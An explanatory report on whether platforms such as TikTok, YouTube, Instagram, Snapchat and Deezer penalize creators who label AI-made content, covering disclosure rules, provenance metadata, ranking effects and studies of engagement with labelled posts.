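# Do platforms penalize creators who disclose AI use, and with what effect?

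## What counts as disclosing AI use, and as being penalized for it?

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several other large platforms require creators to declare when they have used artificial intelligence to make realistic video, sound or images. Creators who do so get an AI label, a visible notice that a post or a whole account contains content made or altered with AI. TikTok announced its label for creators in September 2023, in *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023). YouTube followed in 2024, according to its May 2026 post *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, widened its rule on 2 December 2026. The companies justify the labels by what viewers want. People who come across content that seems real "want to know whether it was made with AI", according to an Instagram announcement quoted in *Instagram expands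 enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Creators still have reasons not to disclose AI use. Viewers may trust a labelled post less or scroll past it, and a creator who leaves the label off may get away with it. If that happens often enough, the creators who lose attention and money because of disclosure rules are mainly those who obey them. People usually summarize this worry as "honesty is punished", but the phrase covers several different claims, which may not all be true of the same video.

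### How AI use comes to light

The simplest form of disclosure is self-disclosure, in which the creator declares the AI use, usually with a switch at upload. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, as of October 2026, the upload form has a field named "AI use", and YouTube labels the video if the creator answers Yes.

Platforms also label content themselves. YouTube automatically labels content made with its own AI tools, files whose metadata records AI use, and, since May 2026, videos in which its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator did not disclose.

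Much automatic labelling depends on provenance metadata, which is information attached to a file that records how it was made. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are called Content Credentials. When a person exports an image from a participating AI tool, the tool writes a record into the file of "when, where and how" the content was made, as TikTok puts it in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*. The tool also computes a hash, a short string that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and signs the record cryptographically. This makes the record tamper-evident, as Fortune (2024) put it, and lets a platform label files made with other companies' software.

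C2PA has two limits. First, a valid signature confirms who issued a record, but it does not establish that the content is factually accurate (LeeYouk, 2026, *Unspectacular Feed*). Second, the record is tamper-evident but can be easy to remove, so a file without provenance metadata may still be entirely AI-made. A screenshot is a new file without the old record, and TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) acknowledges that labels can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. To address this, TikTok started testing invisible watermarks, which are signals in the content itself that only TikTok can read.

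Metadata can also reveal very light AI use. For example, a photo editor that uses AI to resize a picture may leave a signal in the file. According to Meta's help page as of spring 2026, the company handled this by showing an "AI info" label on the post only when AI had created the content. When AI had only modified the content, viewers had to open a menu to find the information.

Some labels apply to an account rather than a single post. In spring 2026, Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" tag for people who regularly use AI tools. Social Media Today reported that the tag would appear on the creator's profile and posts, except posts already labelled "AI info". Instagram later renamed the tag "AI-generated profile" and said it would restrict the reach of unlabelled profiles that feature AI-generated people, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without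 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026). Since December, Facebook's equivalent has been "AI-generated Page".

The remaining category is exposure, in which the platform or someone else, such as a journalist or commenter, reveals AI use that the creator didn't disclose. An automatic label counts as exposure if the creator should have declared the AI use and didn't. What viewers learn from a label depends on its design. TikTok's labels show whether the creator declared the AI use, TikTok detected it, or the content was made with TikTok's AI tools. YouTube uses a single label format for all realistic AI content, so viewers have little basis for telling a voluntary label from an imposed one. Because viewers can hardly punish concealment they can't see, a YouTube creator who is labeled automatically may lose no more goodwill than one who discloses.

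Detection also makes mistakes. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", so a photographer who used no AI tools can still get the label and any losses it causes. YouTube lets creators correct most automatic labels themselves, but not those based on C2PA metadata, its own AI tools or a manual review.

### What creators have to declare

The broadest comparison of the rules comes from Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, who scraped the policy, help and news pages of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 27 of the 40 had published something about how they govern AI content. Only 14 had rules or recommendations on disclosure by users, and these differed a good deal:

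| What creators should declare | Platforms, mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI content | OnlyFans, Pixabay |
| Realistic AI content | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo, YouTube |
| Work in which AI played a significant part | DeviantArt, Medium, Pixiv |
| AI content in political ads | Reddit |
| Any AI content, as a recommendation only | Behance, Flickr |

The platforms with a realism test want to stop viewers from mistaking fabricated content for a record of real events. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv care about authorship, so they require a label on an AI-drawn cartoon even if nobody could mistake it for a photograph. Four more platforms (LinkedIn, Pinterest, X and XHamster) did not ask users to disclose AI use but said they detected and labelled AI content themselves. In all, thirteen platforms said they applied automatic labels, and nine mentioned reading metadata or similar signatures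 to do so.

Gao and colleagues relied on platforms' published rules, which may differ from what the platforms enforce, and some of the rules have since changed. In spring 2026, Meta still required labels only for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, and stated on its help page that images needed none. Meta extended the requirement to photorealistic still images on 2 December, as EconoTimes reported in *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

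TikTok had difficulty deciding which uses of AI should count when it wrote its first labeling policy, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, and platforms still differ. YouTube requires creators to disclose AI use that makes a real person appear to say something they never said, alters footage of a real place, generates a realistic scene that never occurred, or composes music that is the main focus of the video. It exempts many other uses, including beauty filters, AI-written scripts, thumbnails, and voiceovers made with a clone of the creator's own voice. Meta's help page, however, listed a reel with a realistic AI-generated voiceover among the things that require a label. A creator who posts the same narrated clip to both sites could therefore follow YouTube's rules and unintentionally break Instagram's.

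So creators who don't disclose AI use may be following the rules or honestly misreading them, rather than concealing it. They can also have both an innocent reason and a motive to conceal. One creator LeeYouk interviewed, who made finance and economics posts for Instagram, used AI to extend magazine images to fit the layout. The creator considered this a minor adjustment and didn't disclose it, but also worried that a label would make viewers assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. LeeYouk spoke to only two creators at that stage, so the case doesn't show how common the worry is. It does illustrate a complaint that Gao and colleagues also make, that disclosure rules treat AI use as a yes-or-no matter even though creators use it to widely varying degrees.

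### What a creator can lose

Engagement means likes, comments, shares, clicks and similar actions. Researchers count it per post or per view, and the two measures can give different results. If a platform shows a post to half as many people and the same fraction of them like it, engagement per post halves but engagement per view stays the same.

Reach is the number of people to whom a platform shows a post, including the creator's followers and people who see the post as a recommendation. *Instagram and Facebook Will Penalize Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (Torres, 2026) describes a recommendation as a post from an account the user doesn't follow, shown in places like Instagram's Explore page. Recommendation eligibility is whether the platform may show a post to people who don't follow the creator. A post that loses eligibility can still reach followers, so the loss matters less to an established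 account than to a new one with few followers.

Monetization covers the ways creators earn money from their posts. Platforms may pay them a share of advertising revenue or let them charge for access, and creators also earn from sponsors and from selling things.

A recommender feed connects all of these. In outline, the system collects candidate posts for a viewer, drops the ineligible ones, and estimates for each remaining post how likely the viewer is to watch it through, like it, share it or hide it. It then combines the estimates into something like

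$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the estimated probability of action $a$ and $w_a$ is the weight the platform gives that action (negative for hiding a post). The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The estimates depend partly on how earlier viewers reacted, so a post that people skip in its first hour will probably reach fewer people in its second.

It is hard to tell a penalty from the platform apart from a penalty from the audience. YouTube states that a label "alone" does not change how it recommends a video. That can be true even if labelled videos reach fewer people, if viewers skip them because of the label and the recommendation system then shows them less often. The creator sees the same drop in views either way. A platform can end its own penalty by changing a ranking rule, but that wouldn't remove viewers' distaste for labelled videos.

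### Four situations and three comparisons

Suppose a travel creator posts a 30-second video of storm waves breaking over a harbour wall. She can film the storm or generate the video with AI, and if she uses AI, she can disclose it or not.

| Situation | What happens | Views |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | She films the storm from the quay | 10,000 |
| AI used and disclosed | She generates the clip and switches the label on | 11,000 |
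| AI used and never noticed | She posts the same generated clip without a label, and nobody finds out | 14,000 |
| AI used and exposed | She posts it without a label, a local resident points out that the lighthouse is on the wrong side, and the platform stops recommending the video | 4,000 |

She got 3,000 fewer views by labeling the clip as AI-made than she would have if she had left it unlabeled and nobody had noticed. This loss is the label penalty, meaning the loss caused by the label itself when the content is the same. She still got 7,000 more views than if she had left off the label and been exposed. She also got 1,000 more than if she had filmed a real storm, so a casual observer who compared only those two cases might conclude that labels do no harm.

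Comparing the labelled clip with the filmed storm is misleading because the two differ in both content and label. The generated waves are bigger than anything she could have filmed, which added 4,000 views before the label reduced the total by 3,000. With a duller generated clip, the comparison would overstate the label penalty instead of hiding it. If that clip would draw 8,000 views with its AI use unnoticed and 5,000 with a label, it would trail the filmed one by 5,000 views, but the label penalty would account for only 3,000 of them. The other 2,000 would be a content penalty, the loss that AI-made content suffers for its own qualities, labelled or not.

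This problem is worse in data from real platforms, where labelled posts are disclosed AI content but unlabelled posts are a mixture of human work and undetected AI content. The difference between the two groups could be larger or smaller than the label penalty, or have the opposite sign. To isolate the label's effect, a researcher has to show people the same content with and without the label, or find an event that changed the label but not the content.

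When the creator is exposed for concealing her AI use, her views fall from 14,000 to 4,000, an exposure penalty of 10,000. She would have lost 3,000 of those views by disclosing honestly, so the concealment accounts for the other 7,000. Some of that loss comes from annoyed viewers and some from the platform. Views of one video may also understate the damage, since Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Meta will stop recommending accounts that consistently post unlabelled AI content.

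Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A creator deciding between filming a clip and generating it with AI should compare disclosed AI use with no AI use. If she has already generated the clip, she is choosing between the disclosed outcome and the two undisclosed outcomes, without knowing which of those two she would get.

Content penalties and label penalties are hard to tell apart when a platform restricts content for being AI-generated. Gao and colleagues quote Medium's rule that AI-generated writing, "disclosed as such or not", may not go behind the paywall of its partner programme. Gamble mentions in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles* that Snapchat has made wholly AI-generated videos ineligible for recommendation on Spotlight, its feed of short videos. As written, both rules are content penalties that apply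 whether or not the creator discloses. But a platform can apply them only to AI content it knows about, so where detection is poor, they fall mostly on creators who disclose.

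## Do platforms rank or pay labelled AI content less?

YouTube and TikTok tell creators that disclosing AI use won't reduce their distribution. Snapchat and the music service Deezer refuse to recommend fully AI-generated work, so disclosure can't restore reach there. YouTube excludes certain kinds of AI video from monetization and accepts the rest. Even where a platform treats labelled posts neutrally, a label can reduce reach indirectly, through viewers' filter settings or a ranking system that responds to their reactions.

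### What YouTube and TikTok promise

On 27 May 2026, YouTube said that a disclosure label alone does not change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. YouTube had already told creators in a help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, that disclosing "won't limit a video's audience" or affect its eligibility to earn money, and it kept that assurance when it rewrote the page.

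The May statement is about how YouTube's own systems treat a label, while the help page is about how many people end up watching. YouTube only partly controls the number of viewers, because people who dislike AI may skip a labelled video. That probably became more likely with the change announced in May, which moved the label for realistic AI content to directly below the player on long videos and onto the picture itself on Shorts, YouTube's short-video format.

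Because of the word "alone", YouTube's promise would also allow it to ignore the label on an ordinary video but count it against a channel that uploads dozens of near-identical clips a day. YouTube hasn't said that it does this.

TikTok says that turning on the AI setting "won't affect the distribution of your video" as long as the video follows the Community Guidelines, according to a July 2024 copy of its help text. GearBriefly (2026), a small blog for creators, reported the same promise on TikTok's support page in May 2026. TikTok's stated penalties are for leaving the label off. It may restrict or remove a realistic AI post that has no label, according to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), a guide from the marketing software company Hootsuite.

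The condition matters because TikTok's guidelines allow it either to delete a post or to leave it on the creator's profile but make it ineligible for the For You feed, the app's main recommendation feed. *For You Feed Eligibility Exclusion*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded this clause in August 2026, a month before TikTok's revised guidelines took effect. A labelled video that TikTok excludes because of its subject would lose most of its chance of finding new viewers, and its creator could easily blame the label.

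### Rules that apply even to honest creators

In July 2026, Snapchat introduced a rule against recommending wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight. Under Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*, content that people have enhanced or edited with Snapchat's own AI tools stays eligible and carries a notice of the AI use. Snap doesn't make the same promise about other companies' tools, but a filmed video retouched with them isn't wholly AI-generated, so it should stay eligible too. The travel creator's generated storm would be ineligible with or without a label, while her real footage with an AI-brightened sky could still be recommended.

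Snap justifies the rule by pointing to the spread of low-quality, repetitive AI content, but the rule also covers good AI videos. An animator who spends a week on a generated short film loses eligibility along with someone who posts fifty clips a day, so the rule excludes honest creators because of a problem that others caused. The rule is simpler this way, since Snap only has to decide whether a video is wholly AI-generated, not whether it is good.

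Since 2025, Deezer has run a detector on the music it receives. It labels tracks that it identifies as fully AI-generated for listeners and keeps them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer removed more than 42 million tracks from recommendations this way between January 2025 and August 2026, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). By then it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, but these tracks drew only 1–3% of streams.

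Deezer's main concern is fraud. It found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts to collect royalties. Deezer pays nothing for manipulated streams, whether or not the music is AI-generated, and says that keeping AI tracks out of recommendations helps stop them from diluting the royalties it shares among rights holders. Honest AI musicians therefore lose reach, but Deezer still pays for their genuine streams. It has not ruled out removing AI tracks or ending payments for them later.

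YouTube's limits on pay are narrower, and AI video can still earn money. On 16 July 2026, YouTube made it harder for some channels to qualify for the YouTube Partner Programme, which gives channels a share of advertising revenue. According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), the changes target repetitive AI-generated videos, emotionally manipulative content and AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics. YouTube presented the changes as clarifications of its policy on "inauthentic content", its name since July 2025 for an older rule against repetitive and mass-produced videos. It maintained that such videos had never been eligible.

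Enforcement seems to have become stricter. AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube Monetization Policy Changes 2026*, a timeline from a company that serves creators, dates the first major enforcement wave against mass-produced channels to January 2026. That month, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting "AI slop", or low-quality AI content, a top priority for the year, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). AIR Media-Tech also lists a full rewrite of the Partner Programme that takes effect on 1 February 2027.

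In an interview quoted in Engadget's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, YouTube describes itself as "agnostic" about which tools creators use. That fits the rules on repetition and manipulation, which a channel can break without any AI. It fits the avatar rule less well. If a script about a sensitive topic can earn money when a human presents it but not when an AI avatar does, YouTube is treating the videos differently because of the tool. A creator who discloses the avatar, as the labelling rule requires, may still lose the income. This doesn't contradict the May promise, because the loss comes from using the avatar, not from labelling it.

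TikTok's policy on paying for AI videos is less clear. Its Creator Rewards Program pays for original videos longer than a minute, and creators need at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days to join. Storrito says in *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility* that TikTok bars fully AI-generated videos from the programme. FluxNote says in *Can You Monetize AI-Generated Videos on TikTok in 2026?* that AI videos can earn money if the creator labels them. Both companies sell tools to creators, and neither guide is conclusive. Their claims are partly compatible because both also stress originality, so a labelled AI video with a good deal of the creator's own work in it might qualify even if a fully generated one wouldn't. If Storrito is right, a creator who labels a fully generated video is in effect declaring it ineligible for payment.

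TikTok is also preparing to act against whole accounts. In July 2026 it announced that it would test a way to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). On 1 October the test was still some weeks away. TikTok bans spam whether or not it is labelled, so a label presumably offers no protection. A creator who posts labelled AI explainers on personal finance is at more risk than one who posts labelled AI landscapes, especially if the detector flags frequent posting as spam.

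### Does declaring AI use make a creator easier to exclude?

A platform can exclude only the AI content it knows about, so people often argue that rules like these hurt honest creators first.

Whether this is true depends on what triggers the exclusion. Suppose a platform bars AI videos from recommendation and its detector recognizes an illustrative 30% of them without the creator's help. The last row replaces the 30% with 99.8%, the accuracy Deezer (2026) reports for its music detector.

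| What triggers the exclusion | Declared AI work excluded | Undeclared AI work excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The creator's declaration only | 100% | 0% |
| Declaration or detection (30%) | 100% | 30% |
| Detection only (30%), ignoring declarations | 30% | 30% |
| Declaration or detection (99.8%) | 100% | 99.8% |

The argument holds for a platform that relies on declarations, and mostly holds for one that combines them with a weak detector. It fails for a platform that relies only on detection, even with a poor detector, because declaring doesn't change the creator's chances. It also hardly holds when the detector is very good.

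Deezer is the clearest counterexample because it excludes tracks from recommendations based on its own detector, so an uploader gains little by not disclosing AI use. But if the detector were wrong about 0.2% of AI tracks and 0.2% of human ones, it would miss about 180 AI tracks on a peak day and wrongly exclude nearly as many human tracks. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors actually divide between the two groups. Deezer also targets fully AI-generated music, so a song with a human singer over an AI backing track is a harder case.

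Spotify relies on record labels, distributors and other partners to report AI use in a song's credits, so a missing AI credit doesn't prove that a song is free of AI (WinBuzzer, *Deezer Opens Free AI Music Detector for Playlists on Rival Platforms*, 2026). If Spotify demoted songs based on those credits, it would belong in the first row of the table, because it would penalize only artists whose AI use was disclosed. Qobuz, a smaller service, had begun scanning new uploads and its existing catalogue with its own detector by March 2026, so it could also identify AI songs that weren't disclosed.

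Snap hasn't said whether a creator's own declaration of AI use triggers Snapchat's Spotlight rule. Its concession that "no detection system is perfect" implies that it uses detection. If declarations also trigger the rule, creators who declare AI use lose Spotlight every time, while those who stay silent lose it only when Snap detects the AI. Snap could avoid this by ignoring declarations, but then it would defeat the rule's purpose by knowingly recommending videos declared as AI-generated. Any platform that wants both fewer AI videos and honest labels faces this dilemma unless it has a good detector.

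Creators also have to weigh the risk of exclusion against the risk, on some platforms, of being penalized for leaving AI content unlabelled. Facebook has limited the reach of unlabelled AI content since 2 December 2026, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). This kind of penalty can offset the advantage of not disclosing if the platform catches enough of the creators who don't.

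### When viewers filter out AI content

A platform can treat labelled posts neutrally by default and still let viewers choose to see fewer of them. In November 2025, TikTok announced a test of an AI setting in its "Manage topics" menu, where viewers already adjust how much they see of subjects such as dance, sports and food. The setting lets viewers ask for more or less AI content but doesn't remove it entirely. According to the Taiwanese news report *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026), TikTok was still testing the setting on 1 October 2026 and had labelled more than 3 billion videos by then.

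To apply such a filter, TikTok has to decide which videos count as AI. Its announcement doesn't specify whether it will use creators' declarations, its detection models, file metadata or all of these. The existing labels would be an obvious starting point, since they already draw on all three. The recommendation system would then show those videos less often to viewers who have turned the setting down. A creator who declared AI use would lose some of these viewers on every post, including posts where TikTok would not otherwise have detected the AI.

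Suppose 20% of viewers turn the setting down and then see half as many AI videos. A declared video loses 10% of its potential audience. If TikTok recognizes 30% of undeclared AI videos, an undeclared one loses 3% on average. The filter therefore creates a label penalty of 7 percentage points, even though TikTok has no rule against labelled content and viewers have only expressed a reasonable preference.

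A filter could also help a labelled video that has enthusiastic fans, while hurting one that depends on being shown to everybody. TikTok expects that people who enjoy AI-generated history videos, for instance, will use the setting to see more of them, and a label would make a video easier to match with those people. The viewers who turn AI down are also the ones most likely to have skipped or hidden the video. Without them, a larger share of the remaining audience may watch to the end, and the ranking system may respond by showing the video to more people like them.

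Deezer's planned filter is stricter and doesn't rely on creators being honest about their use of AI. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that hides AI-generated tracks, albums and the related artists from search results. It already keeps these tracks out of recommendations. It is uncertain how many listeners will turn the switch on. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos in November 2025, 45% of music streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. The share who use the switch will probably be lower, because people often ask for settings they never use.

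The same survey included a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, and 97% of respondents couldn't tell the difference. Many listeners therefore want to avoid music that they can't reliably identify by ear, so they would have to rely entirely on Deezer's detector. A musician who loses these listeners does so because of how the music was made rather than how it sounds.

### How fewer likes can become less reach

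A label can also reduce reach through the ranking system, even when there is no filter or rule against AI. The system responds to how earlier viewers behaved, so if a label makes a few of them less enthusiastic, ranking can magnify the loss.

In a simplified example, a platform shows a new video to 1,000 people and then sizes each new audience according to how the last one reacted. If 10% of viewers like the video, the next audience is twice as large. Without a label, 10% like it every time, so the audience doubles each round, from 1,000 in the first to 32,000 in the sixth. With a label, 9.5% like it, and each audience is only 1.9 times as large as the one before.

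| | Without label | With label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes per 100 views | 10 | 9.5 | −5% |
| Viewers in the sixth round | 32,000 | 24,761 | −23% |
| Total viewers | 63,000 | 51,162 | −19% |
| Total likes | 6,300 | 4,860 | −23% |

A 5% loss of engagement per view has become a 19% loss of reach, even though the platform applied the same rule to both videos. Real ranking systems are more complicated. They compare each video with the others a viewer might see, so the loss grows if the competing videos are strong and shrinks if most of them are labelled too. If viewers found labelled videos more interesting, the same process would magnify the gain in engagement.

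A video with fewer likes could earn less per view as well as getting fewer views. TikTok bases its pay per thousand qualified views on originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement, according to *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program*, a guide by the marketing company Make Influence. If the pay rate fell by 5% in the example above, the 19% loss of viewers would become a 23% loss of income. The effect may be much smaller under TikTok's actual weights, since engagement is only one of the four factors.

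The label could also lower a video's ranking more directly, without any employee writing a rule against AI. If a platform gives its ranking model the label as an input, the model can learn from past data that labelled videos get fewer likes, and predict fewer likes for a new one before anybody has watched it. An excellent labelled video would then start with a smaller audience because of how people reacted to other labelled videos, and might never reach enough viewers to correct the prediction. On a natural reading, YouTube's May statement rules this out, because the label would be changing how YouTube recommends the video.

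### What outsiders can check

Kapwing, a video editing software company, has counted how much AI content platforms show to new accounts. Southern (2026) reports in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* that the company classified 59% of the videos in a new TikTok account's For You feed as AI slop, about three times the rate on YouTube. In its review of YouTube Shorts, 104 of 500 videos were AI-generated, according to TechRound. These counts suggest that neither platform keeps AI content as a whole out of its recommendations. They don't show how labels affect recommendations, however, because a platform could recommend many AI videos and still favour the unlabelled ones.

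Researchers could test the effect of the label itself by posting matched clips from many similar accounts, labelling a random half, and recording the views hour by hour. If labelled clips got fewer viewers from the start, before anyone had reacted to them, the platform would be the likely cause. Viewers' reactions would better explain a gap that appeared only later. Such a test is awkward to run because a platform may treat near-identical clips as duplicates and, if the clips were realistic AI videos, half of the accounts would have to break the labelling rules.

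A single creator can learn even less. According to TikTok's July 2024 help text, nobody can change the creator's label after posting, so a creator can't remove it to see whether views recover. Creators also can't test the label's effect by adding it to unaltered footage, because TikTok treats that as a violation of its terms.

Creators' accounts of lost reach deserve to be taken seriously, but they seldom identify the cause. GearBriefly mentions creators who avoid the label for fear of losing reach, which is evidence of what they believe. Views and income also fall for other reasons. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* reports that in January 2026 TikTok creators were complaining of sharp pay cuts, which had no stated connection to AI labels. A creator who had started labelling videos that month could easily have blamed the label.

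The platforms could settle much of this. They know whether their ranking models use the label as an input, which posts they have made ineligible and how many viewers have chosen to see less AI content. They can also run an experiment that outsiders can't, in which they show the same video to two random groups of viewers, display the label to only one group and compare how long people watch. A second experiment could hide the label from the ranking model but not from viewers, to separate any loss caused by the platform's ranking from any loss caused by viewers' reactions.

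## What happens to likes and views when posts carry an AI label?

On TikTok, an AI label seems to reduce a post's likes, probably by less than 10%. The evidence on views is weaker. Some researchers have found that labelled videos do better than unlabelled ones, but this is probably due more to which videos get labelled than to the label's effect.

### TikTok before and after its disclosure rule

The largest field study comes from the University of Southern California. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI content, and also ran online experiments. The *Journal of Consumer Research* published the finished paper in 2026. The field data cover 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' newsletter summary, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*.

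Science Says reports that when people know a post was made with AI, it gets 7 to 8% fewer likes and scores 7% lower on a combined measure of comments and shares.

Creators who choose to label their videos differ from creators who don't, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the label's effect. TikTok's rule began applying to everyone at the same time, so researchers can instead compare similar AI videos that the same account posted before and after the rule, when only the later ones should carry labels.

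Other changes in the same months may also have affected likes. TikTok could have adjusted its ranking system, or viewers could have grown tired of AI videos. Researchers usually account for such changes with a comparison group, such as ordinary posts. If likes on AI posts fell by 10% after the rule and likes on ordinary posts fell by 3%, a researcher would attribute only about 7 points to the rule. The public summaries of the TikTok study don't mention a comparison group, so the 7 to 8% figure is less certain than it might seem. The sample of a million posts reduces random error but doesn't rule out other causes.

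The figure could also be too low. According to Partnership on AI, TikTok asked creators to use its upload switch to label content wholly generated or significantly edited with AI. Many creators ignored the request. If the later posts include unlabelled AI videos, the average understates the loss for a labelled post. For example, if half of creators complied, an average fall of 7% would mean a fall of 14% for those who did.

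Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) did use a comparison group in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, their study of a disclosure policy on a large video platform. They compared categories that contain a lot of AI content with categories that contain little. In their preliminary results, plays and likes for AI videos fell after the policy, which agrees with the TikTok finding. But their method assumes that the two kinds of category would have followed parallel trends without the policy, and interest in AI-heavy categories may have been fading anyway.

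The experiments in *Made with AI* isolate the label's effect better than the TikTok data because the researchers control who sees a disclosure. The published paper includes eight experiments (the 2025 version had six), all preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Carney and colleagues report that disclosure reduced engagement both in the experiments and on TikTok. People in an online study aren't scrolling through their own feeds, so the experiments are a better guide to whether labels put people off than to how many likes a real creator will lose. Together, the experiments and the TikTok data make it fairly likely that labels modestly reduce likes.

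### Effort and the bond with the creator

Regular viewers may form a parasocial connection with a creator, a one-sided bond in which they feel they know someone who doesn't know them. Carney and colleagues found that AI disclosures weaken this bond, partly because viewers conclude that the creator put in less effort. Science Says reports that people thought creators who used AI put 15.6% less effort into their work, and felt 14.5% less connected to them.

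A follower of the travel creator may like her storm video partly because they think she stood on a freezing quay to film it. The AI label removes that reason, even if the waves look just as good.

Carney and colleagues also report that concerns about quality, wariness of artificial content and a general aversion to AI don't explain the drop. This is surprising, since most people would guess that a dislike of AI was the cause.

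The paper's best evidence comes from changing what the disclosure says about the tool. According to Science Says, the loss disappears when people consider the AI tool complex and demanding, as with Photoshop's Neural Filters. If viewers simply objected to AI, naming a different AI tool shouldn't have helped. The abstract makes a slightly weaker claim, that disclosures that signal greater effort "can mitigate" the loss.

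Another possible explanation for this result is that viewers inferred that the post contained less AI, as well as more work, because Neural Filters edit an existing picture. Separate experiments are consistent with both explanations. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that a label reduced engagement with identical content, but significantly less when it described the content as AI-enhanced than when it described it as fully AI-generated.

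If the bond with the creator matters this much, the loss should vary a lot between accounts. The Copenhagen researchers found the strongest effect for emotional content, which is consistent with this. Science Says suggests that the effect may not apply to accounts openly built around AI or to technical posts from institutions. Viewers of an account that posts only AI-generated cats, for example, have little reason to imagine a hard-working person behind it, so there is less of a bond for a label to weaken.

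This might also explain an odd result in Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI*. In an experiment with 479 people, an AI notice raised their stated willingness to engage with a product video even though it lowered their opinion of its quality. They saw a screenshot of the video, so they probably had no bond with its creator to lose.

### When labelled videos look more popular

*Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared labelled and unlabelled videos. Kuipers used 25 AI-related hashtags to collect 6,276 TikToks and 6,039 YouTube Shorts, all posted since November 2023. The table shows how the labelled videos differed, with the effect size *r* in brackets. An *r* of zero means no difference, and by convention anything below 0.1 is negligible.

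| Measure | Labelled TikToks | Labelled YouTube Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Higher (0.11) | Higher (0.04) |
| Likes per view | Lower (0.03) | Lower (0.04) |
| Comments per view | Higher (0.06) | Lower (0.09) |
| Shares per view | No significant difference | No data |

Only the difference in TikTok views passes the threshold, and it is still small. A randomly chosen labelled TikTok will have more views than a randomly chosen unlabelled one about 56% of the time. The unlabelled one will have more likes per view about 52% of the time.

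Only 0.8% of the labelled YouTube Shorts showed the label in the video player. The rest had it in the expanded description, where few viewers would have noticed it. As the YouTube column shows, labelled and unlabelled Shorts still differed on every measure, by about as much as the TikToks did. Labels that hardly anyone saw can't have caused much of this, so the videos themselves must have differed, or the ranking system treated them differently. The same could easily be true of the small differences on TikTok.

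Kuipers then checked 154 labelled and 154 unlabelled videos from each platform against the platform's own rules.

| Result of the check | TikTok | YouTube Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled videos that needed no label | 3 of 154 | 105 of 154 |
| Unlabelled videos that needed one | 74 of 154 | 29 of 154 |

Most of the unnecessary labels on YouTube were on clearly unrealistic videos, which YouTube exempts from its labeling requirement. Viewers learn nothing new from a label on a video of a flying dog, so it probably changes few reactions.

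The TikTok comparison is hard to interpret because the unlabelled group mixes different kinds of video. Nearly half of it consisted of AI videos that should have had labels. Most of the rest weren't AI-generated at all, and many of those were tutorials on how to use AI tools. Tutorials may well get fewer views than eye-catching AI videos, regardless of labels.

The thesis estimates that 67% of the TikToks that needed a label had one. But half the videos in its sample were labelled, compared with only 37% of the full TikTok collection. Weighting labelled and unlabelled videos by their shares of the full collection lowers the estimate to about 54%.

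*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok. People shared AI videos about 1.15 times as often as other videos, with or without a label. The researchers, from AI Forensics, a group that investigates platforms' algorithms, tried to find AI videos without relying on labels or AI hashtags. They took the top 30 search results for general hashtags such as #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland, and two people judged each video without seeing its labels or hashtags.

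This is weak evidence against a label penalty. The two rounds of data collection contained 183 and 161 AI posts, including duplicates, and engagement varies so widely between TikToks that a 7% difference would be almost impossible to detect in a sample that small. The posts also came from the top 30 search results, so a video might have been missed if a label had reduced its reach enough.

Li and colleagues also found that labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones, even though AI videos as a whole did worse after the policy. They suggest that explicit disclosure eases viewers' distrust. That's possible, but labelled videos did better whether the creator or the platform applied the label, and creators whose videos the platform labelled may have been trying not to disclose their AI use. Platforms may also notice and label popular videos sooner. Li and colleagues plan further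 work on causes, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

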